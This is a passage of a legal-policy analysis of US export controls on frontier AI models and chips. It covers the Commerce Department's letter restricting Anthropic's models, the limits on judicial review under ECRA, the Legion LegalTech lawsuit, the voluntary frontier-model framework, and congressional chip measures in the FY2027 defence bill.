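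BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion, as does the House's vote for a bill to extend ECRA to remote access. The November 2026 rule on rented chips also supports it, because BIS did not require a licence for the rental itself. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows the earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

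Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign labs, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can transfer much of what a model can do, the government can argue that access gradually gives the technology away.

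Harvard Law Review compares chatbots to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source. Yet the EAR exclude object code from the rule on releases inside the United States, even though the engineer has the whole program to study, which is much more than a chatbot user has.

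The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because distillation may be cheaper and more effective than reconstructing source code. But distillation takes a very large number of questions, so the risk of it would support limits on heavy users or a ban on known competitors far better than a ban on ordinary foreign users, such as a Canadian who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

When users are abroad, the government can argue that Anthropic sends something across a border, so it does not need the special rule on releases inside the United States. But it faces much the same difficulty, because Anthropic sends them only the model's answers, not the model itself.

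The exclusion for published technology also creates a problem for Commerce. If every answer releases the model's technology, Anthropic had already released it to hundreds of millions of people, which starts to look like publication. Harvard Law Review considers the exclusion a plausible defence for the company. The defence would probably fail if a court focused on the weights, because users cannot download them or pass them on, but the same reasoning would make it hard for the court to find that Anthropic had released the technology.

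#### Can interim controls come before identification?

The text of section 4817 is unclear about whether Commerce can impose interim controls before the agencies have identified a technology as emerging. According to the copy of the June 18 letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, the House members also asked whether Commerce would follow the interagency and public process if it applied the control to other developers.

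Kessler told the House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it. He said the departments of State, Defense and Energy help review licence applications but do not have to approve "is informed" letters.

This describes how such letters normally work, but it does not settle what section 4817 requires. If no other agency took part, it is hard to see how the agencies could have identified Fable and Mythos as emerging technologies. Commerce would then have to argue that interim controls exist for dangers that appear before the agencies have had time to meet. Kessler's answer helps the government more under section 744.22, which has no comparable identification process.

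#### Can a rule about military intelligence cover everyone?

Under section 744.22(b), BIS can require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The rule covers any item subject to the EAR, so BIS does not have to put a model on the control list first.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern, since foreign intelligence services would want to find unknown software flaws. But it finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

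The government can argue that a narrower order would not have worked. An agent of Chinese military intelligence can open an account under a false name and connect through a server in France. A ban that applied only to users who admitted to being in China would stop very few such agents.

But banning all foreigners does not solve that problem either, because the same agent could pretend to be American. If Anthropic had been able to tell foreigners from Americans, the letter would have barred a French hospital from using the model but not an American criminal. ECRA's statement of policy calls for controls "only to the extent necessary". Two weeks after the letter, Lutnick exempted foreign employees of trusted partners, which suggests he could have drawn narrower lines from the start if he had taken more time.

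#### How strong is the case overall?

Before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review, which had the letter's text, considered the legal basis novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein also doubted that remote use of a model is an export, so the two views are closer than they first appear.

That doubt is the most serious weakness in the government's position, since neither provision in the letter helps the government if Anthropic exported nothing. Commerce has reasonable arguments for controlling weights and answers that contain specific dangerous information, but it claims control over every use of a model, which goes well beyond both. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the letter in court on June 23.

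### Could another power have done the same?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers services, so a sanctions order would not have to treat a model's answer as a release. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury Department already uses IEEPA to restrict certain cloud-based services to Russia. But the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. One existing emergency order on communications technology is a poor fit because it was designed to keep risky foreign products out of the United States. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials would be another obstacle.

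Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach within export law. BIS could put models with certain dangerous abilities in its temporary control category and publish the technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models caused concern. This would address the complaint that Commerce singled out one company. It would not make remote use an export, which would require a convincing new interpretation of "release" or a new statute.

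### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, on June 2, Trump had issued Executive Order 14409. It directed agencies to create a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers would also choose "trusted partners" to receive the models early.

The order applies to "covered frontier models", which the government identifies using a classified benchmark. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, points out that a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by talking to the government. Section 3(c) states that the order creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

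OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave an early indication of how the system would work. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* reports that the government asked OpenAI to hold the model back temporarily. On June 26, the day of the second Anthropic letter, OpenAI said it had shown the government what its new models could do. It said it would at first release them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases.

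The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. It was also unclear whether a developer that joined could share its models with other governments.

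#### Is this licensing in practice?

Two early articles criticised the order for different reasons. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) said the order contained the main parts of a workable system, but objected that developers did not have to take part. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and tried to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Both appeared before June 12. The Anthropic letter weakened the objection that the government could not compel developers, and strengthened the objection about discretion.

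Officials have since linked the framework to export controls. When Democratic Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. In October Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. Developers have reason to take the remark seriously, because he is a vice chair of the White House's AI task force and manages the government's relations with them.

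The Center for American Progress, a think tank usually close to the Democrats, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The newsletter hightechir adds that developers have commercial reasons to join, because the government helps decide which customers get a model early. But hightechir also considers the possibility that developers could ignore the framework if nothing forced them to take part.

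The critics are formally wrong, because no law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model in the United States, and a developer that refuses to cooperate commits no offence. But Commerce could send that developer a letter the same day, and losing all its foreign customers, or all its customers, would cost far more than waiting 30 days. For a large developer with users around the world, this is so close to licensing that the difference matters mainly in court.

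The system lacks the published criteria, decision deadline and clear way to appeal that companies normally get from a licensing law. Anthropic's complaint was partly about these gaps. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. At the July hearing, Democratic Representative Gregory Meeks criticised the growing use of private letters in place of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler replied to similar concerns that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

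Keeping the benchmark secret is partly justified, because attackers could learn from it which abilities the government fears most. That risk does not explain why the administration also withheld the rest of the framework, such as who makes decisions and how long the decisions take.

Allied governments have their own objection. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that the order gives the US government a preview before anyone else, and that the Anthropic letter showed how tightly Washington can control an American developer. The letter made no exception for Britain, even though Anthropic had worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards before launch.

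The threat of another letter may also become less effective at home. The earlier letter closed Fable to Americans only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. If developers start to verify their customers' nationality, Commerce could cut off foreign users without affecting anyone else. That would make the power easier to use against a foreign threat, but a letter would then not stop an American from using a jailbroken model to attack an American hospital.

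## Who can check the executive when it controls exports?

Courts and Congress can both check how the executive uses export controls, but Congress has closed the usual route for challenging a federal agency. A company that objects to a licence requirement must show that the Commerce Department plainly broke the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) or violated the Constitution. The challengers lost both of the leading cases under ECRA.

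### What section 4821 removes

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default rules for federal agencies. An agency making a rule must usually publish a proposal, accept public comments and explain its final decision. Anyone harmed by the decision can sue. The court examines the administrative record, the documents the agency relied on. It can cancel a decision that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers or skips a required step.

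Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, "functions exercised under" the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) are exempt from the requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), except for the formal hearings that companies can have before they pay civil penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often invites comments anyway, as it did for the November 2026 rule on remote access, but nobody can sue it under the APA for ignoring them.

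A dispute over files for 3D-printed guns illustrates what ordinary review can do. The State Department had treated posting such files online as an export under the Arms Export Control Act, which shields fewer decisions from the courts. In July 2018 it settled a lawsuit by the company Defense Distributed and allowed publication through a temporary rule change and a letter. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later. In *State of Washington v. United States Department of State*, Judge Lasnik (2019) cancelled both the rule change and the letter. The department had earlier warned that terrorists could use the files to make guns that metal detectors would miss, and the settlement did not explain why the department had changed its position.

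In 2020 the government transferred control of the files to the Commerce Department. The next year a federal appeals court held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the transfer under the Administrative Procedure Act.

### Claims that Commerce exceeded its powers

Courts can still stop officials who act outside their statutory powers, under the doctrine of ultra vires review. When FedEx sued on this basis in 2019, Commerce argued that section 4821 ruled out such claims too. Judge Bates (2020) disagreed in *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, reasoning that the section refers only to the APA and that the government's immunity from lawsuits does not protect officials who exceed their authority.

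FedEx paid $500,000 to settle 53 alleged violations involving aircraft parts and equipment it carried to France and Pakistan. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the company's software flagged recipients only if their names exactly matched entries on the Entity List. FedEx, which handles about 15 million packages a day, objected that Commerce could penalise it for helping customers break the rules even if it did not know they were doing so.

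The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal agencies, ruled against FedEx in July 2022. Judge Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, set out three conditions for an ultra vires claim:

- Congress has not expressly barred all judicial review.
- The challenger has no other procedure for raising the claim.
- The agency "plainly" exceeds its powers and violates a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

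Both sides agreed that FedEx met the first two requirements. The third is so demanding that Millett, quoting an earlier case, called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The Supreme Court repeated the comparison in a 2025 case about nuclear waste.

FedEx asked for a less demanding test because Congress had removed only APA review. Millett refused, since that test would have given the company much the same claim that Congress had taken away. FedEx also could not point to a clear rule in ECRA that civil violations require knowledge. Congress had required wilfulness for crimes but left it out of the provision on civil penalties.

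Eleven days later the same court applied the test to the Entity List. Commerce had listed Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, over alleged forced labour. The company denied the allegation and argued that ECRA did not permit the listing even if it were true, because the provision on the list refers to threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, and human rights appear only in another part of the statute's policy. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, replied that a separate clause lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute unless the law prohibits it, and that nothing in ECRA prohibited listing a company over human rights.

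These decisions make it very hard to hold Commerce to ECRA's limits. In an ordinary case, a company can win by showing that Congress never granted the agency the power it used. Here the company must also find a specific prohibition, and the catch-all clause fills many gaps in Commerce's authority.

Katsas also doubted that courts could use ultra vires review to enforce an agency's own regulations. That view would weaken a challenge to the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, because the objection that BIS stretched a rule about military intelligence to cover every foreign person rests mainly on the regulations. ECRA's instruction to use controls "only to the extent necessary" may not help either. Bates suggested that a claim based on those words could raise a political question, which the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president.

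The best legal claims would rely on the few firm prohibitions in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Dong argues that the Act's ban on licence fees is specific enough for a claim to succeed where those in FedEx and Changji failed. This would help a challenge to the government's share of chip sales.

Ordinary review has become more useful to challengers since 2022, so ECRA's exemption from it now puts them at a greater disadvantage. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what the statute means. A company with the better reading should now win an ordinary APA case, but it can still lose under ECRA if Commerce's mistake is not extreme.

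### The case for limited review

There are good reasons for the exemption. If BIS had to propose a chip ban and wait 60 days for comments, Chinese companies could use that time to stock up. BIS may also be acting on intelligence about a buyer, and a public record could reveal how the government obtained it.

Judges also know less than officials about foreign armies and weapons programmes. Millett wrote that courts owe "substantial deference" to the agency that runs export controls, because the controls concern national security and foreign policy. If a court wrongly blocks a control, the mistake is harder to correct than if it wrongly upholds one. The government cannot recall chips or model weights that have left the country, but a company can usually complete a delayed sale later.

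These arguments are strongest for urgent letters and weaker for a measure such as the remote access rule, which BIS issued about three years after it began considering restrictions. Secrecy also does not require a complete exemption, because judges can read classified evidence in private.

### Due process

ECRA does not bar constitutional claims. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be clear if it wants to bar them, and section 4821 does not mention them.

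The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking away liberty or property without "due process of law". FedEx argued in the district court that the rules violated this guarantee because it could not realistically inspect every package. Bates asked only whether the rules were rationally connected to a legitimate purpose, the usual test for economic regulation. He found that they were, since large carriers know the rules and have the scale to follow them. FedEx did not appeal this part of the decision.

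A claim about unfair procedure might do better. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned American company, to sell wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. Two years later the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let the company respond. Anthropic could have made a similar argument about the June letter, which it said did not explain the security concern. Winning would have given Anthropic an explanation and a chance to respond, but Commerce might not have changed its decision. A foreign company with no property or presence in the United States generally cannot make this claim.

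### From encryption code to model weights

A more ambitious argument relies on free speech law. In the 1990s, the government required licences to export strong encryption software and treated posting the code online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student in California, sued for the right to publish it.

A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for him in 1999. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a system in which people need official permission before they speak. The First Amendment allows such systems only with strong safeguards, including a firm deadline for decisions and prompt court review, and the export rules lacked them.

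The court later withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court heard the case of an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that code also makes computers do things, and that the government can regulate this function if it has a substantial interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules passed this test.

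Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. Programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to run, but training produces billions of numbers that nobody wrote and few people can interpret. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a chatbot's answers are in ordinary language. Foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, though American customers could claim a right to receive the answers. The Supreme Court recognised such a right in 1965, in a case about political mail from abroad.

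Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. Bernstein's case suggests why the government might want to include them. If a court did treat weights as speech, it would ask whether developers could get prompt judicial review of a licence decision. Section 4821 removes the usual form of review, which protects Commerce from ordinary lawsuits but could weaken its position in a free speech case.

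National security could still outweigh the speech claim. Lasnik recounts that in the dispute over gun files, a Texas judge and then an appeals court refused to suspend the controls while Defense Distributed pursued its First Amendment case. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a statute that required the video app TikTok to find a new owner or stop operating in the United States. However, Congress had debated and passed that law, and a letter from one department would not carry the same weight.

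### What the tariff ruling changes

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The government had relied on the act's power to "regulate" importation, but six justices concluded that this does not include taxing imports. They did not decide whether the emergencies President Trump had declared were genuine, and they left the act's other powers in place, including the power to block transactions and prohibit exports.

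This holding does little to help a company that objects to a licence requirement, because in ECRA Congress expressly told the president to control exports. It matters more if the government demands payment for a licence.

The court's reasoning could help a company challenge Commerce when it interprets an old statute in a new way. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress. They rejected the government's argument that the doctrine should not apply to emergencies or foreign affairs. An AI company could argue that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to let Commerce decide who may use a chatbot. BIS's long-standing view that cloud services are not exports would support the argument, because judges applying the doctrine are suspicious when an agency claims a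 new power under an old statute.

But only three justices adopted that reasoning, short of a majority. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by ordinary methods of reading statutes, and the other three would have upheld the tariffs.

The major questions doctrine can also conflict with the ultra vires test in the FedEx case. If ECRA is unclear about chatbots, the doctrine favours the company because Congress has not clearly authorised the control, while the FedEx test favours Commerce because Congress has not clearly prohibited it. No court appears to have decided which should prevail. In the tariff case, the justices interpreted IEEPA for themselves and did not ask whether the president's error was extreme.

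A company could also argue that Congress may not delegate this much power over exports, but that argument is unlikely to succeed. The Supreme Court requires only an "intelligible principle" to guide the official who receives the power, and it last struck down a federal statute for lacking one in 1935. A year later, in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.*, it upheld Congress's decision to let President Franklin Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. ECRA gives officials considerably more guidance than Roosevelt had.

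### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It relied on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, 2026, 11 days after Commerce's letter to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction suspending it in the meantime.

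Commerce had sent the letter to Anthropic, so Legion had to show that the government was responsible for Legion's loss. According to *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026), Legion argued that Anthropic had merely obeyed the order.

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the complaint alleged that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA. Section 4821 was an obvious obstacle to the APA claim. For its ECRA claim, Legion argued that no export classification covered cloud-hosted models. That argument might persuade a judge in an ordinary case, but BIS can control unlisted items by letter, and Legion would still have needed to identify a specific prohibition.

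As the Harvard Law Review noted, Legion argued that the models are "informational materials", which neither IEEPA nor ECRA lets the government restrict. That limit is a possible prohibition, so this argument fits the ultra vires test better than the other claims. But whether AI models qualify is unsettled, so a judge could easily find that the prohibition was not "clear".

#### Why the order's withdrawal matters

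No judge appears to have ruled on Legion's claims. Commerce lifted the order on June 30, a week after Legion sued, and Fable returned the next day, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Federal courts decide only live disputes. If the government withdraws an order, it can ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot because the plaintiff no longer needs the court's help. For example, Bloomberg Government's *Unions Drop Lawsuit to Enforce Biden-Era Labor Executive Order* (2025) reports that construction unions dropped a lawsuit about two weeks after the government told the court it had rescinded the policies they were challenging. A claim for money can prevent some cases from becoming moot, but ultra vires review offers only an order to stop the unlawful conduct.

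Withdrawing a challenged order does not always end the lawsuit, because an agency could otherwise drop its policy whenever someone sued and bring it back later. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had removed an American citizen from its No Fly List during his lawsuit. The Supreme Court let the case continue because officials had failed to show that they would not put him back on it for the same reasons. Courts can also hear disputes that end before a judge can rule but are likely to recur between the same parties.

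Legion could use both arguments. The order was brief, and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, has since suggested the bureau could use such powers again. But Legion would have to show a real prospect that another order would cut off a model it uses. A judge might consider that speculative, particularly if the next dispute concerned another developer. Commerce may therefore be able to impose and lift several such orders before a court decides whether using a model is an export.

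#### Why a company may prefer to negotiate

Anthropic did not join the lawsuit. When reporters asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working with it to resolve the matter quickly.

Anthropic had practical reasons for this approach. Changji lost in an appeals court two years after its listing, while Anthropic had its models back in less than three weeks. An exporter also depends on BIS for future licences, and officials can offer compromises that a court would not order.

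Companies make concessions when they negotiate, however. Steptoe reports that Anthropic promised to look for weaknesses in its own security, involve the government in later launches and report misuse. FedEx gave up its right to challenge its settlements in court. Such terms can give the government more control than a court would have allowed, and settling by agreement produces no ruling to guide later companies.

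Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The government had to submit its administrative record, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called "slim" in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). In August the court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. A month later, a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld a separate designation under another law on national security grounds, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports. A company that obtains fuller review can still lose if judges defer to the government on security.

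### What Congress can demand to see

ECRA gives Congress, but not private challengers, a right to information. Commerce must provide "any information obtained at any time" under the Export Administration Regulations if the chairman or senior minority member of a relevant committee asks for it. This right is especially useful to the minority party, which normally cannot issue a subpoena without majority support.

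Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used this power on July 23, 2026, to request documents from Kessler about a gap in the chip controls (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). Huawei had used a shell company to order what may have been millions of advanced chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In January 2025 BIS responded with its presumption that advanced chips from factories like TSMC's need a licence.

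That presumption relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. Warren argued that when the administration stopped enforcing the rule, factories could again make chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries. In her request, she also asked about enforcement, on which Kessler had not given her a clear answer.

Members of Congress generally may not publish a company's confidential information unless the full committee decides that secrecy would harm the national interest. It is unclear whether a court would enforce a single senator's request for information. The D.C. Circuit allowed members of the House to sue under a similar disclosure law in 2020, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2023 after the members dropped their case.

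Even a complete answer would not itself change an export control. BIS tightened its rules for chip factories in November 2026, four months after Warren's letter, but the law did not require it to act on her criticism.

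## What can Congress settle by statute?

Congress can take an export decision away from the executive by writing it into law. In December 2026 it was close to doing this for AI chips. On December 8, House Republicans released the final text of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which includes three measures on chips: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. On December 9, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) described Congress as on track to pass the measures within days. The Senate also has to approve the text before it goes to the president.

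Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Sponsors like to attach other measures to it because a president cannot veto only part of a bill. To reject the chip provisions, President Trump would have to veto the whole bill. He vetoed the defence bill for 2021 over other provisions, and Congress overrode him.

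### How wording widens or narrows discretion

A statute under which Commerce "may" require a licence leaves officials free to do nothing. If it says "shall", they have to act. Beyond that choice, drafters have several ways to set how much officials can decide:

- Flat ban: the agency must refuse every licence for a described item. Officials decide only whether an item fits the description.
- Floor: no licence may issue unless the sale meets minimum conditions, such as independent testing of the chips. Officials can ask for more but cannot accept less.
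- Waiver: the president may set the rule aside for a stated reason. A waiver "in the national interest" is easy to use. One reserved for emergencies at least makes the president declare an emergency.
- Required finding: an official must certify something before acting, for example that a sale will not delay American orders. Courts rarely second-guess such findings, but somebody has to sign them.
- Advance notice: Congress learns of a decision before it takes effect and has time to object.
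- Sunset: the provision ends on a set date unless Congress renews it. When a ban expires, the executive gets the decision back. When a power expires, the executive loses it, at least on paper: presidents kept the export rules going under emergency powers whenever the Export Administration Act lapsed.

A flat ban is also easier to enforce in court than the general policy statements in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). An order to deny all licences would count as the "clear and mandatory" prohibition that the FedEx test requires. But it may be hard to find someone to challenge an unlawful licence, since the chip's buyer and seller both want the sale. An American customer still waiting for the same chips might be able to sue.

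### Why a resolution against a licence must survive a veto

Many statutes once let one or both houses of Congress cancel an executive decision without involving the president. One of them applied to Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya who had overstayed his visa. Immigration officials let him stay in the United States, but the House of Representatives overruled them by a resolution of its own. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held this unconstitutional because changing a person's legal rights is legislation, so both houses had to pass the measure and the president had to have the chance to veto it.

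The ruling weakened Congress's control over arms sales. In the 1970s Congress had given itself the power to stop a major sale by a resolution of both houses that did not need the president's signature. In 1986 it replaced this with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president who has proposed a sale will normally veto a resolution against it, so opponents need a two-thirds vote in each house to block the sale, and 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto.

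Congress has never stopped an arms sale by this procedure. It came closest in 1986, when both houses voted by large margins against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Ronald Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 the Trump administration used the emergency waiver in the arms sales law to skip the review period for more than $8 billion of sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales, but Trump vetoed them all, and no override attempt won a majority of the whole Senate.

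This record understates Congress's influence somewhat. Reagan dropped shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the Saudi package to win votes. The State Department customarily consults senior members of the foreign affairs committees before formally notifying Congress of a sale, and their objections have delayed some sales for months.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the AI OVERWATCH Act, describes the bill's review of chip licences as the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. That is true of the waiting period, but the process lost most of its force after *Chadha*. Congress might be more willing to use it against chip sales than arms sales, because arms usually go to partners and few members want to be seen defending sales to China. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act with far more than the two thirds needed to override a veto. But voting for a general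 rule is easier than voting against a particular sale that a president of one's own party has approved.

Congress could strengthen its position by requiring a joint resolution of approval, as it does for certain nuclear cooperation agreements. The president would then need a majority in both houses for each licence, instead of the third of one house needed to sustain a veto.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

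Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025, shortly after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), treated all advanced chips the same, requiring a licence for each sale, certifications by Commerce and 30 days' notice to Congress. The committee approved a revised version on January 21, 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). According to Lawfare, the revision split chips into two tiers and put the H200 and AMD's MI325X in the tier that Commerce could still license.

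Mast's June amendment to the House defence bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), was stricter than what followed. It required Commerce to deny every licence for a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more if the buyer was in a "country of concern" or had its headquarters or ultimate parent there. The list covered China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State could add other countries under a US arms embargo. The ban covered Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of 36,000. The text contained no presidential waiver and no end date.

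For slower chips such as the H200, Commerce had to send two congressional committees the application and the proposed licence. It also had to certify that:

- the licence had enforceable safeguards ensuring that the buyer had not supported, did not support and would not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern
- the sale would not harm the US defence industrial base, including the supply of chips to American buyers
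- the sale would not reduce the US lead over that country in installed computing power
- the sale would not harm national security

The first certification alone might have stopped most sales to large Chinese technology companies, because Chinese law requires companies to help the security services. The June text required Commerce to explain how the licence would deal with such laws.

It also cancelled existing licences. Most of the chips that Commerce had approved for Chinese companies by May 2026 had not shipped. The text required Commerce to refuse new licences until two weeks after it sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, but set no deadline for the strategy. Commerce could therefore have ended the freeze quickly with a short document or prolonged it by never finishing one.

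Congress would have had little time to block a licence. A joint resolution had to become law within 30 days of the committees receiving the certification. If Commerce sent the notice between July 10 and September 7, it had to wait 60 days before approving the licence, but the resolution's deadline stayed at 30 days. Because the Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, both houses would have had to pass a resolution within about 18 days to leave any time for an override. The 2025 version gave such resolutions priority in both houses, using the Senate procedure for arms sales, but the June text left this out. Congress could still have passed an ordinary law after the deadline, but the chips might already have been in China.

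#### What the final version changed

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the bill in the Senate. WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) gives his summary of the final text, in which the ban on the most advanced chips lasts at least 18 months. Before Commerce licenses a slower chip, it must certify that the sale will not undermine American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing rules on who may use the chips and for what, or give unauthorised parties remote access. These certifications closely follow the conditions in the January 2026 rule on the H200 and require much less of Commerce than the June text. The summary does not mention cancelling existing licences or a presidential waiver. Faisal reports that Congress would still have 30 days to block a licence.

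Banks presents the ban as support for Trump's policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already presumes denial for Blackwell chips, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly prevent Trump from approving those sales later. Senate negotiators had shortened it from two years to 18 months, according to a July article from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). If the 18 months run from December 2026, they end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. A two-year ban would have lasted until his final weeks.

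Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the final text would also make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips. The Remote Access Security Act would only allow Commerce to require one.

Congress can order the executive to permit exports as well as forbid them. The June text, for example, would have loosened one control by letting American companies that met security standards put advanced chips in their own data centres in most countries without a licence. The companies would have had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and limit ownership from countries of concern to 10 percent.

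### Tracking chips and restricting the machines that make them

The Chip Security Act applies after a chip has left the country. The text offered in June for the House defence bill gave Commerce a year to require exporters to equip advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether someone had diverted them (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Faisal describes the requirement in the negotiated version as location tracking or inventory monitoring. Foreign buyers will presumably have to accept it in their contracts.

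This leaves Commerce a lot to decide, because a regular count of chips in a warehouse is much weaker evidence than a signal from the chip itself. Shortly before the final text appeared, Nvidia announced that it would require many foreign cloud customers to use its tracking software. That may make the mandate cheaper to follow and may influence what Commerce accepts as adequate.

The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced it on April 2, 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 20 days later, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the original bill would have banned exports of certain lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, to all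 of China. It also named five Chinese chip companies as restricted buyers. BIS can normally add companies to its restricted list or remove them through a committee, but only Congress could have removed these five from the statute.

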